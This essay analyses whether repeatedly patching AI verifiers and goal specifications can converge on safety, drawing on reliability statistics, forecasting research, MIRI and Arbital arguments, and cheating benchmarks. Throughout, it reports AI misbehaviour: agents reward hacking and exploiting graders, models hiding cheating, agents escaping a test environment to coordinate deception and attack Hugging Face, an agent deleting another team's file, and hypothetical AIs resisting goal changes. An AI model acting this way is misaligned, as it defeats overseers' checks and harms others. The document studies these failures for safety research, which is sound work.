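A finite number of faults can seem endless if some are much rarer than others. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) uses this to explain why large programs become reliable more slowly than the simplest models predict.

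A fault that affects a share E of random tests survives t tests with probability e^(−Et), so any single fault soon becomes unlikely to survive. But Brady and colleagues argue that in a large system with many faults, the chance that the next test fails is about k/t, where k is a constant. This matches measurements from IBM's mainframe operating systems.

Suppose a verifier has one loophole that affects 1 in 10 random attempts, another that affects 1 in 100, another that affects 1 in 1,000, and so on. Designers patch each loophole when an attempt reveals it. After 100 attempts, the next attempt has about a 1 in 210 chance of revealing another loophole. After 1,000 attempts the chance is about 1 in 2,100, and after 10,000 it is about 1 in 21,000. After t attempts, designers have patched the common loopholes and the rarest hardly ever appear, so most of the remaining risk comes from loopholes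 that affect about 1 in t attempts.

Cutting the failure rate tenfold therefore takes ten times as much testing. Reaching an average of 10,000 hours between failures takes at least 10,000 hours of testing. The failure rate would fall much faster if there were only a few loopholes and they occurred about equally often.

If the failure rate falls as k/t, the total number of faults found grows like k ln t, as in the Musa–Okumoto curve, although here the supply of faults is finite. Lecture slides from Colorado State University (2020) call the model's "infinite" label misleading, since the formula works as long as its prediction stays below the number of faults originally present. So patching could still end even if the total keeps rising slowly, though the end may be too far away to matter.

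Brady and colleagues also warn that a tester's results are a poor guide to how the program will perform for anyone who uses it differently. In their experience, when one team has reached diminishing returns, a new tester often finds several important bugs quite quickly. They therefore recommend having different testers work in parallel. For a patching loop, that would mean using several attackers with different habits instead of one attacker with a larger budget.

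### Forecasting failures before they happen

A test can reveal more if researchers measure how close each attempt came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful answers in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model may comply with a request only once in 10,000 samples. A single sample would probably record a refusal, just as it would for a model that never complies.

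They estimated the chance of a harmful answer for each request in a small test, took the ten highest, and extrapolated to a much larger number of requests. They relied on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. It suggested that the logarithm of the highest chance should shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If that factor is one half, each tenfold increase takes the square root of the chance. With invented numbers:

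| Requests | Highest chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 32% (forecast) |

The test of 1,000 requests might contain no harmful answers at all, but the trend would still be a warning.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were within that range. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution.

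They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In this test, the forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

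Designers could try the same approach on a verifier by estimating how often an attacker succeeds from each of many starting prompts. This might warn them about loopholes that three attempts per task would miss. It would need many samples, though, and if the attacker never succeeds from a prompt, designers learn little about how close it came.

The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt or other changes in the kinds of requests. Their largest test was at most a thousand times the size of the sample behind the forecast, while companies may handle billions of requests. The researchers suggest continuing to update forecasts after release. In a patching loop, designers would also have to make a new forecast after each patch.

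Searching directly for bad behaviour has different weaknesses. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimizer may find cases too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones because it searches in the wrong place. Using both methods would give designers some protection against the failures of each.

### What a credible stopping test would need

The final attacker should be stronger than the one that helped write the patches, and preferably a different model. In the loop that stopped at round 2, Gemini 3 Flash had stopped finding loopholes, but Claude Opus 4.7 could cheat as easily as before. Designers should also repeat the test whenever the optimizer gains new tools or a stronger model replaces it.

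This attacker needs the verifier's code and a record of the patches. After the KernelBench loop by Zeng and colleagues, attackers without the code almost never succeeded, even though many loopholes remained.

Designers should decide in advance how many attacks to try. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks of the kind tested would succeed, they need 299 independent attacks in a row to fail, all after the last patch. If one succeeds, they should patch the loophole and restart the count. Even a success rate below 1% may be too high if a single success would be disastrous.

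A failed search is more convincing if the same attacker can find loopholes that the designers already know about. The designers could hold back some known exploits from the patching loop, or plant new loopholes in a copy of the verifier. Suppose they plant 20, and the attacker finds 12 of them and 30 others. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the attacker finds about 60% of loopholes, so there were about 50 unplanted ones and it missed about 20. The true number missed is probably higher, because people can plant only the kinds of loopholes they can think of. If the designers have used the known loopholes to write patches, they need a fresh set for the next test.

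Finally, the verifier has to accept honest work, including solutions unlike those it has accepted before. In one of the Terminal Bench tasks used by Zeng and colleagues, a proposed patch accepted all 11 stored solutions. A fresh solver then produced a legitimate solution that needed another file, which the patch didn't allow it to submit. The fixer restored access to the file and kept the new defences. Fresh attempts don't replace stored solutions, though. Across all the tasks, leaving out the fresh solver made no clear difference to Claude Opus 5's honest success rate, but leaving out the stored solutions reduced it from 91.2% to 87.6%.

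## Does this make patching an unsound basis for AI safety?

Even a good stopping test leaves some chance that a serious loophole remains. The maintainers of a programming benchmark can live with that, because they can write another patch when somebody finds it. Some researchers argue that nobody should accept the same chance with advanced AI, so patching can't be what keeps such systems safe. Their argument goes roughly like this:

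1. Advanced AI systems search hard for ways to meet their goals.
2. They have a rich set of options, which grows as they become more capable.
3. Designers cannot state exactly what they want.
4. So however many patches the designers can realistically write, the highest-scoring option will still be a harmful one.
5. At some point, a failure will do damage that nobody can correct.

Arbital's pages supply most of the first four steps. The fullest recent statement of the wider case is *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reviewed it. The essay concludes that if researchers build superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity) with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

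### Will advanced systems search that hard?

MIRI argues that solving long problems is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A long task keeps producing obstacles, so a system that finishes it must keep trying and be good at getting around them. The chess program Stockfish, for example, immediately finds another way to try to win when an opponent blocks its plan. By the same reasoning, a prohibition is one more obstacle, and the skills that make an AI useful on long tasks also help it find the nearest unblocked strategy.

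OpenAI has seen something like this in its own work. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence helps long-running models solve difficult problems but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

Christiano's objection, in the comments under Arbital's page on the nearest unblocked strategy, was about which systems people will build. If designers want to maximize something they can't define explicitly, they need a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. A formula with added exclusions is only one of many hopeless designs. Christiano therefore took the argument as a reason to reject explicitly defined goals, not as a problem for AI in general. AI researchers who dismiss the problem may expect advanced systems to work differently.

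Yudkowsky replied that it was hard to find anything he and Christiano sharply disagreed on, but suggested they might disagree about whether the advanced systems that matter will choose actions for their consequences, or maximize anything at all over a rich space. Yudkowsky thought these systems would. Christiano preferred an "approval agent", which takes the actions its overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky bet that such agents would also maximize something once somebody worked out the design in more detail.

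Today's chatbots offer a partial test of this bet, since developers train them to earn approval. Christiano was right that nobody builds them around a formula for happiness with a list of banned drugs. But the language models that Wolf and colleagues trained on simulated approval still learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. MIRI also calls flattery a predictable result of training for approval. So Yudkowsky seems to have been right that this kind of training would still leave loopholes.

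It is less clear that advanced systems will use every loophole they can find. EleutherAI compared two models that were about equally able to find exploits, but one used them without being asked far less often. Training can apparently produce a capable system that leaves many loopholes alone. MIRI expects systems to become more single-minded as they get better at long tasks, which would make such systems harder to produce.

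### Do patches break as capability grows?

Arbital's *Patch resistance* illustrates its forecast about capability with an AI that tries to make people smile more. People now smile mostly when they are happy, so a weak AI with this goal would do things that people like. A stronger one would propose fixing smiles in place with metal pins. Smiling and happiness went together among the weak AI's options, but they need not among the stronger AI's new ones. A patch has the same weakness, because designers can check it only against the options available when they write it.

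Arbital adds that commercial pressure makes this worse. A company that needs its product to run today has good reason to patch until the visible problems stop, and little reason to ask whether the patches would still work in a much more capable system.

One reply is that designers can limit a system's options by withholding tools, accounts and network access. MIRI answers that a superintelligence buried underground without a network connection might do no harm, but it would also be useless, and people build AI because they want it to change things. This is true of the extreme case, but less drastic limits can leave a system nearly as useful. When Zeng and colleagues moved their tests out of the agents' reach, for example, far fewer blind attacks worked and the agents' honest work got no worse.

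Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. But more capable models weren't more likely to cheat, according to CyberScoop, and the researchers think developers' training methods are to blame for the cheating. That counts against a simple version of Arbital's forecast, in which each gain in capability brings more exploits. Even a constant rate of cheating could become a worse problem if the models do more important work.

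These results also come from systems that people can still mostly supervise. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, several researchers who are otherwise fairly optimistic expect the difficulty to change once AI surpasses people. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, describes current work as alignment "on easy mode". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be particularly likely as systems become more powerful than humans, because they will then be able to do radically more, including hiding what they do. Arbital's forecast is about jumps of this size, which nobody has yet observed.

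### Does anyone still have to spell out human values?

The third step has held up least well. Arbital compares human values to the word "poisonous", which is simple for people to use even though an exact description of every non-poisonous molecule would be extremely long. "Do X, but not in a low-value way" sounds simple for the same reason, and it would close every loophole at once if the AI's idea of "low-value" matched what people mean. Arbital expressed doubt that labelled examples would be enough to teach an AI this.

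Developers have since trained language models on vast amounts of human writing. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso told the publication Transformer that this produces something that understands human values "fairly innately". If that is right, designers can refer to values without listing their details, and one sentence can replace many patches.

But the system also has to act on what it understands. MIRI points out that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values. In AISI's tests, models failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half said that the rule-breaking was wrong when a user challenged them. Whether they misunderstood the rule or ignored it, a good description of cheating somewhere in their training data didn't stop them from cheating.

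MIRI itself is less concerned with stating the goal than with getting any chosen goal into the system. It compares training to evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who want many other things. For example, a taste for sweet and fatty food once led people to good nutrition but now leads them to junk food. A reader objected that genetic fitness is neither a simple nor an exact target, so the comparison is looser than MIRI suggests.

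If MIRI is right, though, patching has a problem that better specifications can't solve. The designers could arrive at a perfect reward function and still train a system that pursues something else, such as an imperfect stand-in that happened to earn the same reward during training. The specification would have converged, but the system might still behave badly in a new situation.

### Does a harmful optimum always survive?

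The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three alone. A system with a slightly wrong goal could search hard through a growing set of options, and its remaining errors could still all be harmless. A shop robot might take a needlessly long route, for example. The fourth step also requires the assumption that the highest-scoring option will be harmful. Arbital's argument from the complexity of human values supports this assumption for an AI that maximizes a simple formula and can rearrange most of the world, but much less for one with a few tools and a detailed, learned idea of what people want.

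Repeated failure may also mean only that designers are missing an idea. A comment under *Patch resistance* compares this to research on hard problems, where each promising approach tends to have at least one gap that nobody can close. Researchers generally can't close the gap until they understand it, but after that the rest is often easy. Lean's developers had a similar experience when they spent a summer patching the kernel and then produced a proof. But they had an exact definition of a sound kernel, and nobody has an equally exact definition of safe behaviour in general.

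### When nobody can undo the failure

People can tolerate endless patching as long as each failure does little harm and can be reversed. Email providers have patched their spam filters for decades, and email remains useful even though spammers still get around them.

Suppose instead that each round of patching carries a chance p of a failure from which nobody can recover. The chance of getting through n rounds is then

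(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without an irreversible failure is 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero with more rounds. But p may shrink as designers learn. If it is 1% in the first round, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the chance of getting through 100 rounds is 95%, and the chance of getting through a million is still 87%. So a patching loop can be fairly safe even if it shows no sign of ending, and a loop that would have ended after three rounds is still a disaster if the second failure is fatal. The likelihood of an irreversible failure along the way therefore matters more for safety than whether patching converges.

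OpenAI's case for releasing AI in stages depends on keeping that likelihood low. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once pictured artificial general intelligence as a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing systems. On that view, it made sense to treat weak systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, so OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this approach iterative deployment.

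In July 2026, OpenAI described a patching loop in which the failures came early enough to fix. During limited internal use, a long-running model failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access.

Most of the failures that users report are also small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want* is a collection of 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which an AI classifier sorted by severity:

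| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| No rating | 27 | 0.7% |

Nobody has verified the reports, and people don't post about every failure, so these shares may be quite inaccurate. Still, the reports suggest that some irreversible failures already happen, though each affects only one user or company.

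Failures can also spread beyond the developer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack began as ordinary reward hacking. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

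OpenAI doesn't claim that every failure will be correctable. Its post lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible harms, and describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. If a model's risks become unacceptable, the company expects to test it in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users or release only tools that the model has produced.

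Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to where the post places the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it subtly tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would be a reasonable default if failures were reversible. But evidence of an irreversible failure arrives too late, so a developer would need good evidence of safety before the release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought OpenAI's post was mostly very good but strongly disagreed with several of its key assumptions.

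### Is there a first critical try?

The fifth step appears in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which says that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. MIRI gives two reasons to expect such a try. First, many problems don't appear until a system is dangerous, so designers can't practise on them. Second, patching only works while people can still edit the system, and a sufficiently capable system will resist changes to its goals because a new goal would make it worse at achieving the old one.

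One reader asked whether an AI could be made to pursue its goal while accepting that the goal may change. Another pointed out that people can easily stop today's language models, which typically run inside a container with an interrupt button. The July escape shows that containers can fail, but not that a model would resist changes to its goals.

Garriga-Alonso doesn't think there will be a single critical try. In this view, companies can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. New models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly.

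In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *The Problem*, a defender of the essay argues that gradual progress does not remove the difficulty. The commenter compares AI to a dragon raised by a city that it will one day be strong enough to burn down. Whatever the keepers learn from the baby dragon has to work the first time on the adult, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up. The commenter also imagines two dozen things changing between the safe stage and the dangerous one. If keen observers see early signs of 12 and anticipate another six, the remaining six will still surprise them.

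A critic replied that every lesson has to carry over to new conditions, and that lessons often do. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Anyone arguing that safety methods will probably fail therefore has to explain what changes and why it matters. The critic accepted one such explanation, which is that an AI working against its developers may behave well until it can win, so its earlier good behaviour is weak evidence. But the critic saw no reason why methods that had prevented such scheming in a long series of models should stop working just when a takeover becomes possible.

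Christiano, whom another participant quotes, agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can still learn something about it from earlier experiments and failures.

That distinction seems right, and it limits the argument. It is a good argument against giving an AI the power to do irreversible harm just because designers have fixed all its failures so far, but it gives little reason to avoid patching systems whose mistakes people can notice and undo, or using those mistakes to prepare for more powerful systems. The hard cases are systems that can hide their mistakes, because designers may think mistakes are still reversible when they no longer are.

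### Lists of permitted actions

If endless patching is dangerous at that stage, designers need an alternative, such as Arbital's list of approved kinds of plan. They will still have to revise the list, but most of the failures that prompt a revision will be refusals to do something useful, which usually do little harm and are easy to reverse.

The list of permitted actions can still contain mistakes, because an approved action may be harmful in some circumstances. Faisal describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Any list for this job would have to include deleting files from the cache. The designers could limit the permission to files that nobody is using, but that would be another patch, and it would require a reliable way to tell which files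 are in use.

Harmless actions can also add up to a harmful plan. Twenty permitted actions allow about 10 trillion sequences of ten steps, too many for designers to check individually. And if one of the permitted actions is "run a program", the list excludes very little.

### Asking for help

A system could instead ask people whenever it isn't sure that an action is acceptable. In a simple case, there are n candidate rules for what people forbid, and one of them is right. The system acts if every remaining candidate permits the action, refrains if every one forbids it, and asks otherwise. Each correct answer rules out at least one candidate, so the system asks at most n − 1 questions and never does anything forbidden.

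This is the same counting argument used to bound the number of counterexamples in program synthesis, except that here the system is corrected before it makes a mistake. It also has the same weakness, which is that the system may have to ask an impractical number of questions if each answer rules out only one candidate. Designers can reduce the number by letting the system act without asking when an action is very unlikely to be forbidden, but this leaves some risk that it will do something forbidden.

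The guarantee also fails if none of the candidates is right. If all of them treat old files as safe to delete, the agent in the build cache will delete the other team's file without asking. Armstrong's proposal had the same problem with doubts that designers never thought to express. So designers would have to keep repairing the set of candidates, and would discover some gaps only after the system had confidently done something wrong.

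People also have to give correct answers. MIRI argues that human feedback stops working once an AI proposes plans that people can't fully understand. OpenAI says it is exploring systems that notice their own uncertainty and ask for clarification, and tools to help people supervise them.

### Milder optimization

Designers can also make the search less extreme. The best-known proposal is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which draws on fairly ordinary options, such as plans a person might choose. It ranks them by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of always taking the best.

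If q is 1%, the quantilizer picks any given plan at most 100 times as often as the person would. In general, its expected harm is at most

h/q,

where h is the expected harm from the person's own choices. If the person would choose a disastrous plan once in a million times, a quantilizer with q at 1% chooses it at most once in 10,000. An ordinary optimizer might choose it every time. This limit holds even if the designers have never thought of the disastrous plan, so they don't have to patch it.

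The limit protects less as the system makes more decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in the first 10,000 decisions is 63%. The limit also has to apply to whole plans, not to each step separately. If the system picks each of ten steps from the top 1%, a harmful sequence could become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as before, which makes the guarantee worthless.

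Common loopholes remain a problem. Suppose one in 200 plans from the original source exploits a loophole, and all of these score higher than any legitimate plan. They then make up half of the top 1%, so the quantilizer exploits a loophole half the time. Designers would still want to patch such loopholes, and would have to check that the source itself was safe. But they could concentrate on loopholes that people or existing systems use fairly often, which are the easiest to find in tests. Weird options, which designers are worst at foreseeing, would matter much less.

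### Training for judgement

Some developers try to rely less on rules. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, mostly aims to develop good values and judgement, but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. Transformer notes that this approach depends on models already understanding words such as "helpful" and "harmless". OpenAI similarly hopes that teaching models the spirit of human intentions, as well as explicit rules, will help prevent reward hacking.

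A model with good judgement wouldn't need a separate rule for each colour of vase. It might also avoid a loophole that nobody had noticed, which no patch to the specification can make it do. Khalifa and colleagues found that penalizing one kind of cheating reduced another, which suggests that training can have broad effects like this, although much of the cheating remained.

Developers still have to decide which answers show good judgement and train the model on those decisions. The judge, whether human or AI, then serves as a goal specification with its own loopholes. For instance, a model might learn to sound thoughtful because thoughtful-sounding answers get good ratings. Developers can then revise the text, add examples or retrain the judge. One such repair may cover far more cases than a single prohibition would, but its effects are harder to predict and test.

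MIRI makes a more fundamental objection, comparing current training to teaching a tiger not to eat its trainer. The tiger learns which behaviour leads to which results, but it doesn't come to care whether the trainer survives. MIRI may be wrong that language models learn this way, but developers can't yet rule it out by looking at behaviour alone.

### How often released models cheat now

The build cache test belongs to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks without being told to. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and repeats each variant five times:

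| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

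The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimates are rough (Gray Swan's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. So capable agents don't inevitably cheat often, and something in how developers train their models makes a big difference. Newer models can also improve. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than its predecessor, and the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

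These rates can't show that anyone's patching has converged, because a model may ignore a loophole that is still open. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs. When Zeng and colleagues asked it to cheat on their patched tasks and let it read the verifier's code, it succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. The tasks were different, but the comparison shows that a model can cheat much less often than its environment allows. Further training that rewards the score could make it cheat more.

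The rates are also averages across scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, which would badly mislead a developer whose product mostly does that one kind of work. The rate counts a trivial shortcut the same as deleting another team's files. Even if 0.8% were typical of real work, a million runs would include 8,000 with some cheating, and the fifth step of the safety argument depends on how bad the worst of those could be.

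To test for convergence, researchers would have to track the rates through several generations of more capable models, using new scenarios each time. The record so far is uneven. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports simulated cybersecurity tests of OpenAI models, with GPT-6 Astra's protective filters switched off. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, now has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list, but that benchmark tests different behaviour, so it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed this problem.
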